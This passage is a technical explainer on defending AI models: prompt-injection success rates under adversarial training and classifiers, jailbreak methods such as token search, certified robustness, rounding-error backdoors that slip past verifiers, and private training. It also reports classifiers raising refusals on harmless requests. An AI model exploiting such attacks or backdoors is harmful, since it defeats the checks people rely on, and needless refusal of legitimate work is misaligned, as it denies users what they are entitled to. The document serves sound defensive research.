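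Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.5's defences describes a similar use of reinforcement learning. During training, the model encounters injections in simulated web pages and is rewarded for spotting them and refusing to comply. Without other safeguards, an internal attacker given 100 attempts per test environment succeeded in 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% on Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger drop on a later browser test, from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 5 was apparently zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder.

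These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models differ in much more than their training against injections. The choice of attacks may also matter. Anthropic generated the attacks for its September browser test against Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models. If the July test worked the same way, it was probably hardest on Opus 4.8, the version after 4.7.

OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. An attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 is still worse at resisting injections that arrive through tools and outside content than those typed into a chat.

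### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier, a second model that checks text for attacks. An input classifier checks the prompt, or each web page an agent opens, before the main model acts on it. An output classifier checks the response.

Adversarial training does not increase the computation needed to serve a model of a given size, whereas a classifier runs on every request. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the standard estimate that a forward pass takes about 2 × weights × tokens operations. By that estimate, a classifier with a tenth of the main model's weights adds roughly a tenth to the computation if it processes the same text once. Checking a response repeatedly as the model generates it takes more computation. Activation classifiers need less because they read numbers that the main model already computes. OpenAI added them to its defences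 against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

For many developers, a classifier's practical advantages will matter more than the extra computation. They can update it without retraining the main model, and a firm that only rents access to a model can still put a classifier in front of it.

In Anthropic's tests, adding safeguards often reduced the success of attacks more than changing the model did. The figures below are success rates for attacks on agents. The rate for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. The other rates are the share of all attempts that succeed.

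| Model and task | Without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browsing | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 2.05% |

Before the upgrade, Opus 4.5's safeguards reduced the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, so the quality of the classifier matters a great deal.

Classifiers also make mistakes on harmless requests, and whether they examine the prompt or the response affects how many. *Beyond the Prompt* tested a type of language model that refines a whole response at once. Without a defense, the model refused 12.22% of XSTest requests. A classifier that examined the prompt left that rate unchanged. One that examined the response caught additional attacks but raised refusals substantially. Combining the two resulted in a refusal rate of 15.56%.

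Anthropic softens the effect of false alarms by passing some flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them. In a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, classifiers for cyber and biological misuse sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to Opus 4.8, including about half of the coding runs. The benchmark is full of attacks, so this share is weak evidence about everyday use. Still, a user with a legitimate coding task may get a less capable model.

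### The attacker's effort

All of these percentages depend on how hard the attacker tried. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer's screen without safeguards, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, Fable 5.1 was compromised in only 0.3% of coding cases after 15 attempts. An attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, and in 31 of 40 scenarios it succeeded at least once in 200 attempts. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target or try so often. Still, a company that saw only the 0.3% figure would badly underestimate the model's vulnerability.

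Even on a single benchmark, results can change over time. In July, Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September it was 4.8%, after the reported results had expanded to include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the computation an attacker needs, much as security engineers estimate the effort of breaking a code. They tested ten open models with three attacks and recorded how many operations each attack used before it succeeded on half of the harmful requests. Token search took 20 times as much computation against a model with 7 billion weights as against a related one with 0.5 billion. A second attack, which wraps the request in templates and uses far less computation than token search, took only 2.8 times as much against the larger model and still succeeded 94% of the time within ten attempts.

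Safety training had similarly uneven effects. Training one 4-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning on attacks written in natural language reduced the success of a prompt-rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but the success of token search rose from 36% to 67%. The team suspects that token search produces strange strings unlike anything in the training data. A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would have concluded that the training worked. These tests were also fairly mild, with ten attempts per request and no attacks adapted to the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks beat 12 defences with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

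Thorough testing can easily take longer than training. In the same experiments, one run of token search on 200 harmful requests took about 3 to 10 hours on a graphics processor, and the team ran it ten times for each model. Fu and Wang's training had taken less than 17 minutes per model, though perhaps on different hardware. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested on only 40 harmful requests because the search attacks needed so much computation, so each additional success for token search raises its success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

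## Certified robustness: how it is computed and what it guarantees

Adversarial training gives a developer a robustness figure that a later attack may lower, whereas a certificate establishes that one input is robust to every permitted change. There are too many permitted changes to test each one. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, the number of possible images has more than 3,700 digits. Researchers therefore calculate a limit on how much any permitted change could affect the model's output. This limit usually overestimates the effect, so a robust input may fail to get a certificate, but an input that gets one should be safe.

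### Propagating bounds through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose a toy network takes one input, *x*, and computes two class scores, 3*x* and 2*x*. At *x* = 1 the scores are 3 and 2, so the margin, which is the winning score minus the other, is 1. The network's answer stays the same as long as the margin is above zero.

If an attacker can move *x* by up to 0.1 from 1, the first score, 3*x*, lies between 2.7 and 3.3, and the second, 2*x*, lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The margin is at least 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5, so the input is certified. If the attacker can move *x* by up to 0.3, the same calculation gives 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5, so the input is not certified. But the true margin is 3*x* − 2*x* = *x*, which is still at least 0.7. The method fails to certify the input because it combines the lowest value of the first score with the highest value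 of the second, which no single *x* can produce. Such errors build up over many layers.

More careful methods carry formulas rather than ranges from layer to layer, and would give the exact answer here. A neuron's output typically bends because the neuron replaces negative values with zero, and these methods lose precision because they have to enclose the bend between straight lines. An exact verifier treats the two sides of each bend as separate cases, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations when *n* neurons could fall on either side. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

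*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that leading verifiers could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases on a small adversarially trained network. A review by appliedAI, a German institute, describes a compromise called semidefinite programming, which gives tighter limits than straight-line approximations. With standard solvers, its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, so doubling that number multiplies the time by 64. A later version handled a network with 20,000 neurons and two million weights, which is still tiny by current standards.

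*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the organisers run every verification tool on the same hardware, so the tools are easy to compare. The contest uses standard file formats for the networks and the properties to prove, which should also make it easier for a developer to try several verifiers on one model. However, according to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, the contest compares only methods based on bounds, and there is no equivalent for the other two main ways of getting a certificate.

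On an ordinary network, fast methods may certify almost nothing. appliedAI describes an early method that certified under 10% of the data on adversarially trained networks, even for a very small *r*. Developers therefore use certified training, which adds the calculated worst case to the loss so that training favours weights for which the calculation is tight. This lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Cullen and colleagues add that carrying bounds through every layer takes so much time and memory that it limits model size.

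### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A developer who knows the constant can get the answer and the certificate from a single run of the network. For changes measured by their Euclidean length, Brau and colleagues give this formula:

certified radius = margin / (√2 × Lipschitz constant)

A network with a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.34 therefore has a certified radius of 0.24.

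The usual way to bound a deep network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product can be far larger than the true constant. Even the exact constant can certify too small a radius. The toy network's scores have a constant of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so the formula certifies a radius of about 0.2, although the answer does not change until *x* has moved by 1.

Designers get better results by building the network from layers that cannot stretch distances. The standard choice is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the product of these constants is also 1. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a Lipschitz network of this kind on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so a large margin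 is not evidence of robustness unless the constant is also small. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found an update that needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. They also dropped convolution, the standard building block of image networks, after proving that a simple type of convolution preserves distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their largest network has two billion weights and takes 17.8 minutes per pass over ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors. An earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million weights took 10.5 minutes. Extra computation is therefore no longer the main obstacle for Lipschitz networks.

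### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, works with almost any architecture. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the certified radius is:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

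Moving the image by a distance R moves all its noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. For any underlying network, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most R/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most R/σ. The majority answer can change only once these two shifts close the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the formula. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is therefore also a Lipschitz method. The noise limits how fast the vote can change, even if the network is erratic.

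Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The runner-up class cannot have more than the remaining probability, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses this version on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001, which is the chance that an unrepresentative sample produces too large a certificate.

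Suppose σ is 0.5, the failure probability is 0.001 and every copy gets the same answer. If the true value of p_A were *p*, then *n* copies would all agree with probability *p*ⁿ. The lower limit is the *p* for which *p*ⁿ equals 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

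Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the radius by only about 55%, even if all the copies agree. If 1% of 100,000 copies disagree, the radius drops to roughly 1.15, which is smaller than the radius for 1,000 unanimous copies. Adding more noise increases σ in the formula, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, so fewer copies agree.

If one run of the model takes a millisecond of processor time, a certificate takes about a second with 1,000 copies and 100 seconds with 100,000. Cullen and colleagues note that a company can spread the copies over many processors, because each run is independent and needs only enough memory for the model. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. A developer could avoid most of that computation by certifying a test set before release and issuing no certificates afterwards. The deployed system would still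 have to run the model on several copies of each input, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the underlying model.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around the input.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% failure rate rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that a lower rate would take many more copies. The second point looks weak, because doubling the number of copies in the unanimous case squares the failure probability. Reducing the failure rate from 0.1% to one in a million at the same radius therefore takes only twice the computation. But no amount of sampling brings the probability to zero, so anyone who needs an absolute guarantee has to use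 another method.

### Certified and clean accuracy

The table shows results for Lipschitz networks from Hu and colleagues. Sizes are Euclidean lengths, measured with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on real and synthetic images, and the ImageNet networks only on real ones.

| Dataset and network | Size *r* | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best earlier network (68 million weights) | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
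| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt (512 million) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2 billion), trained for small changes | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, earlier network (51 million) | 1.0 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt (2 billion), trained for larger changes | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures apply to much smaller changes than the 73.71% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained model, so they are less competitive than they look. A length of 0.14 allows an attacker to change one value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a level. The adversarially trained model was tested against changes of 8 levels in every value, a length of 1.74. On ImageNet, the certified network is much less accurate on unaltered photographs, classifying 57.0% correctly,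 compared with 83.9% for the best adversarially trained network.

Smoothing can be applied to any model, but it also depends on special training. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists earlier results on CIFAR-10 for image changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5. Three smoothing methods certified 10.2% to 12.8% of images when the underlying model was trained without noise, which is hardly better than guessing among ten classes, and 55.7% to 69.8% when it was trained with noise.

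Larger models improve certified accuracy only in some cases. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a 32-layer network four times as wide, increasing it from about 64 million weights to a billion, and certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no gain. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, a larger network raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a perturbation length of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the dataset was too small. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so continued gains soon require enormous amounts of data.

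Mangal and colleagues argue that none of this shows an inherent conflict between accuracy and certification. They cite a 2023 result by Leino, one of the team: when images of different classes lie far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist, one such classifier has a Lipschitz certificate equal to the true distance to the nearest change of class. The result does not show that training can find this classifier, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that approximating it takes a bigger network than robustness alone would.

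Certification now extends beyond image classification to segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz networks to this task and describes the extra training computation as limited.

### Language models

Attention, the operation with which a language model relates each token to the others, has no Lipschitz constant. Because it multiplies parts of the input by each other, its output can change at an unlimited rate, just as *x*² keeps getting steeper as *x* grows. Brau and colleagues describe replacements that do have a constant. One compares tokens by distance instead of multiplying them, but the limit on its rate of change weakens as the text gets longer. They know of no transformer (the attention-based design behind language models) that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those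 of convolutional networks.

Brau and colleagues discuss a method for text that measures distance by counting token edits, and certifies robustness to a certain number of edits with a single run of the network. Such a certificate suits typing errors and swapped words, but not long jailbreaks or thorough paraphrases.

Smoothing avoids the problem with attention because it doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects attacks in network traffic, using 200 noisy copies of each input. In four tests, certified accuracy ranged from 59.4% to 81.7%, while between 91.4% and 100% of correctly classified samples withstood an actual attack. The gap probably exaggerates how pessimistic the certificates are, because the second figure excludes samples the model originally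 misclassified and the attacks were generated using a different kind of model.

These are all classification tasks, in which the answer either changes or stays the same. A chatbot can word the same refusal in many ways, so it is unclear which property of its output a certificate should guarantee. A developer could certify a separate classifier that screens prompts, but that would guarantee nothing about what the chatbot writes.

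### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer cannot change. They point out that this is a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, as papers often describe it, only if the original answer was right. Researchers can check this against the labels of a test set, but a deployed model's inputs have no labels.

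A wrong answer can have a valid certificate. For example, a classifier could ignore its input and give the same class a probability of 0.75 for every image. With σ at 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every image a radius of about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, nine out of ten of these certified answers would be wrong. Certified accuracy, the standard measure, would be 10% because it counts only correct answers. But a user who sees a single answer and its certificate cannot tell from them whether the answer is correct.

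A model can also certify an input that an attacker has already altered. Suppose a photograph of a cat lies 0.4 from the boundary with "dog". An attacker moves it by 0.9, which takes it 0.5 past the boundary, and the model certifies "dog" with a radius of 0.3. The certificate correctly proves that the model predicts "dog" for every input within 0.3 of the altered photograph, even though that label is wrong.

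Mangal and colleagues appear to contradict this with a theorem that a certified input cannot be an adversarial example. The theorem assumes that the attacker cannot move an input further than the certified radius. The original image then lies inside the certified region around the altered one, so the model must give both the same class. A system built to withstand changes of 0.9 would require a radius of at least 0.9 and would reject the altered cat image. Cullen and colleagues accept that the model's answer stays the same if the attacker stays within a known limit. The disagreement is about whether an operator can know such a limit, and for most systems open to the public there is little reason to think so.

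Certificates may also help attackers. Someone who can see the certified radius knows that no smaller change will work and can begin searching beyond it. Cullen and colleagues cite their own earlier research on this and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. Secrecy will not stop an attacker who has the model's weights and can calculate the radius. Mangal and colleagues note that when a system rejects uncertified inputs, an attacker can exploit failed checks to make it less useful, for example by altering harmless inputs until the system rejects them.

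The guarantee also covers only the stated kind of change. Cullen and colleagues work out how a certificate for one measure of distance translates to another. For an image with *d* values, a Euclidean radius of R guarantees nothing about changes that move every value by more than R/√*d*. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 corresponds to about two-thirds of a brightness level per value. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually allows for changes of up to 4 levels. Even the larger ImageNet certificates in the table above therefore miss many changes that nobody could see, and they generally do not cover rotating a photograph.

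### Rounding errors that void a proof

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision the result is 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's conclusions about a trained network.

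In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors triggered by differences in rounding. They added a neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits that computes a sum that is sensitive to rounding, and used the result to switch the network's behaviour. The altered classifier had 98.11% accuracy at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Other backdoors reacted to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of images in a batch. One was active when a graphics processor processed a single image but not when it processed ten.

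All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed the precision backdoor. All eight also missed the hardest order-based backdoor, although it never became active in any of the computing environments the team tried. They offer no working remedy, but think a verifier will have to know exactly how the deployed system carries out its arithmetic.

Lipschitz certifiers have had similar failures. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier that could wrongly calculate a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with tiny weights, which would mean that no change to the input could affect the output. The paper presents a replacement whose code is mathematically proven to follow the theory.

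Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether even this replacement could produce false certificates. On three ordinarily trained models, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and he found none for real test images at the usual radii. He then tampered with the models by adding a huge constant, such as a million, inside the network and subtracting it at the output. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but it causes large rounding errors on a computer. The tampering reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On handwritten digits, 24 of 9,549 certificates were false, as were 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. These are minimums, because the search could have missed some.

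Rounding therefore seems a minor concern for a developer who certifies a model trained in-house, but it matters much more to a company that downloads a model from a stranger and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe. Murray's certifier adds a limit on the rounding error, rejects the certificates he had shown to be false and still takes only milliseconds per input. It loses little certified accuracy on most of the models he tried, but it works only for simple networks without convolution or attention.

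### Is a bounded guarantee worth having?

Mangal and colleagues share many of these doubts about the threat model but still defend the research. They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, because a model that can be fooled by changes nobody can see is not fit for security-critical use. They also doubt that anyone can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A proof needs a numerical limit, and simple distances provide one. Researchers can extend the approach to some other changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation.

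Their other main argument is that certification ends the cycle of attack and defence within the stated limit. They prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy even under attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as images of different classes lie at least 2*r* apart and small changes never alter the correct label. The bound applies to average accuracy on inputs like those in the test set, so it gives little information about a system whose users send different inputs.

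These arguments make a good case for continuing the research and a weaker one for relying on certificates in a product. Cullen and colleagues answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by predicting that the word "guarantee" will make people complacent about other safeguards. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with how companies have used differential privacy in advertising. A company that treats certification as one safeguard among several would avoid most of the danger.

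A company that accepts these limits still faces practical obstacles. In 2023 Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were not widely adopted, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still rated research projects on certification at a low level of technological readiness. They called for a shared, audited code base and for papers to report time, memory and hardware in a comparable way. They also noted that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary inputs lie, since the number of other images within that distance may range from none to all of them, depending on the dataset. A developer therefore has to study the data before choosing a radius, and the standard results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give little help in choosing one for other kinds of images.

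## Differential privacy in training: noise, compute and lost accuracy

A certificate limits the effect of changing an input, while differential privacy limits the effect of changing a training record. The definition compares training on a dataset D with training on a dataset D′ that differs from it in a single record. Training involves chance, so either dataset could produce many different models. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

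Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

With ε = 2, and leaving δ aside, no training result can be more than e^ε, or about 7.4, times as likely with a record as without it, or the other way round. If an observer thinks there is an even chance that the developer trained on a certain person's record, studying the finished model can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, a probability of 88%. An observer who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%. δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails, and developers usually set it near or below one divided by the number of records.

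| ε | e^ε | Highest probability an observer can reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

These limits describe the worst case, and real attacks usually learn much less. A model trained at ε = 8 may therefore leak very little, even though the proven limit is weak at that value. The limit holds whatever anyone later does with the finished model, as long as they don't use the training data again.

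### One step of DP-SGD

In a model with two weights, a batch of four examples might have the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). Ordinary training would average them to get (1, 1), mostly because of the first example.

DP-SGD first clips each gradient to a maximum length, here 1. The first gradient has length 5, so it shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The other three are already short enough. The clipped gradients add up to (1.6, 0.8), and no example contributes a vector longer than 1. The developer then adds random noise to each number in the sum. If the noise is (−0.8, 0.4), the sum becomes (0.8, 1.2), and dividing by four gives (0.2, 0.3). The weights move by this amount times the step size, as usual.

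Clipping changed the ordinary average from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2), and noise then changed that to (0.2, 0.3). A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε for all of training from the amount of noise, the number of steps and how often each record is likely to be sampled.

### Why batches have to be large

The noise has to hide one example's contribution, which clipping limits to a length of 1 regardless of batch size. VaultGemma, Google's privately trained language model, used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. Each of its billion weights gets its own noise, so the combined length is about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000. The clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to a length of at most 1,000, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the signal. With 518,000 examples, the signal could be up to 518,000 long, while the noise would still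 be 19,000. The actual signal is much shorter than this maximum because the examples' gradients point in different directions. Training can still work when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise is random at every step and partly cancels out.

Bigger batches take more computation per step. They also use each record more often, so keeping the same ε requires more noise, and beyond some point enlarging the batch further helps very little.

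*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the strength of the noise grows with the square root of a network's layer width, while the clipped signal stays about the same. Making the layers four times as wide therefore halves the signal relative to the noise. Changing the step size cannot fix this because it multiplies both. The usual rules for carrying settings from a small test model to a large one therefore fail under DP, so tuning requires a lot of compute. The paper's replacement rules match the ratio of noise to signal in each layer, and they worked on several kinds of network, including GPT-2.

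### The price of clipping

DP-SGD must measure the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. Ordinary training computes only one gradient for the whole batch, using large matrix multiplications that graphics processors handle well. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so separate gradients for a batch of 64 examples take 128 gigabytes. *FlashDP* (2025) adds that moving all these gradients in and out of memory interrupts the combined operations that keep a processor busy.

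*Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to avoid storing each example's gradient, which is to run the backward pass twice. The first pass finds only the gradients' lengths. The software then scales down the loss of every example whose gradient is too long, and the second pass produces the clipped sum directly. For text, the extra memory still grows with the square of the text's length or of the layer's width, whichever is smaller. The paper's own method estimates the lengths from a few dozen random projections. With a one-billion-weight Llama model, it used up to 40% less memory and halved the computation for the largest layer, with about the same performance. The privacy analysis has to allow for estimates that are too low, which can let through gradients that are too long.

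How much time clipping adds depends heavily on the software. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training on a model with three billion weights and needed over 80 gigabytes on each processor. Larger models ran out of memory. The usual tools for training big models split each gradient across many processors, so no processor has a whole gradient to clip. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat the overhead of clipping as minor, because Google's compiler spreads the work for individual examples across the hardware. But they put a complete copy of the model on every processor, which works only for fairly small models, and they say other arrangements need more study.

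### What the scaling laws predict

McKenna and colleagues studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between model size, batch size and number of steps. They trained BERT models, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights and 18 levels of noise. They fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise left in the average gradient after dividing by the batch size. Privacy accounting can convert any combination of ε, dataset size and batch size into a noise-batch ratio, so the team could predict results for settings they had not run.

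For a training run of 10²² operations, the best model would have about 10 billion weights without differential privacy and about 100 million with it. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, but for private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight. A small model leaves more of the computation for large batches.

The table shows where extra computation stops helping. Each person contributes one text sequence, and lower loss is better.

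| People in the data | ε | Useful computation (operations) | Best model size (weights) | Sequences per batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 million | 510 | 7.28 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 78,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.36 |

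With data from 10 million people, loosening ε from 1 to 4 lowers the loss from 3.73 to 2.81. Keeping ε at 1 and using data from 100 million people lowers it further, to 2.26. This favors a company with a billion users over a hospital, which has data from far fewer people. A loss of 7.28 is equivalent to guessing a missing token from about 1,450 equally likely ones, and adding processors would not lower it.

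Relaxing the privacy guarantee helps less than one might expect. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to weights was closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training. Some of the extra computation comes from poor settings, though. The settings McKenna and colleagues chose needed 5 to 100 times less computation than common ones for similar loss and privacy. They blame the poor settings on a lack of clear, simple guidance on how to configure DP-SGD.

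The laws come from one family of small models and one dataset, and they assume that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio. The team tested this assumption and found that smaller batches did better than larger ones at the same ratio when the noise was high, but could not explain why.

### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's chips. Each chip held the whole model and clipped the gradients of four examples at a time, repeating this 64 times before every update. The average batch had about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, about four passes through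 the 13-trillion-token dataset. The final loss was within 1% of what the scaling laws predicted.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion training tokens and 512 chips for Gemma 3 1B, the ordinary model of the same size as VaultGemma. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the same number of tokens for a model with two billion weights. VaultGemma processed about 26 times as many tokens as Gemma 3 1B. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations for VaultGemma and 1.2 × 10²² for Gemma 3 1B. The Gemma 3 figure excludes the computation used by a larger "teacher" model whose predictions Gemma 3 was trained to copy. The chip counts are of little use for comparing computation, because the chips are of different generations and the reports do not give training times.

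| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

The technical report concludes that private training now gives models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The largest version of GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the difference is nearer six years, and VaultGemma scores well below it on HellaSwag, where guessing would score 25. Gemma 3 was trained with the help of a teacher model, so DP probably doesn't account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. All of these models are tiny, so the comparison doesn't show how far private training is from the best commercial models, though that gap is certainly much larger.

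Since VaultGemma, nobody seems to have released a larger language model trained from scratch with DP. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could take data from a billion people, a generous ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They contrast this with an ordinary model of about 20 billion weights trained on two billion examples.

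### Missing facts and false statements

The largest gap in the table, on TriviaQA, is partly a result of the privacy guarantee. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model essentially does not know it. No better algorithm can change this, because protecting a sequence means not learning what only that sequence contains. Better methods could, however, help the model learn facts that appear in many sequences.

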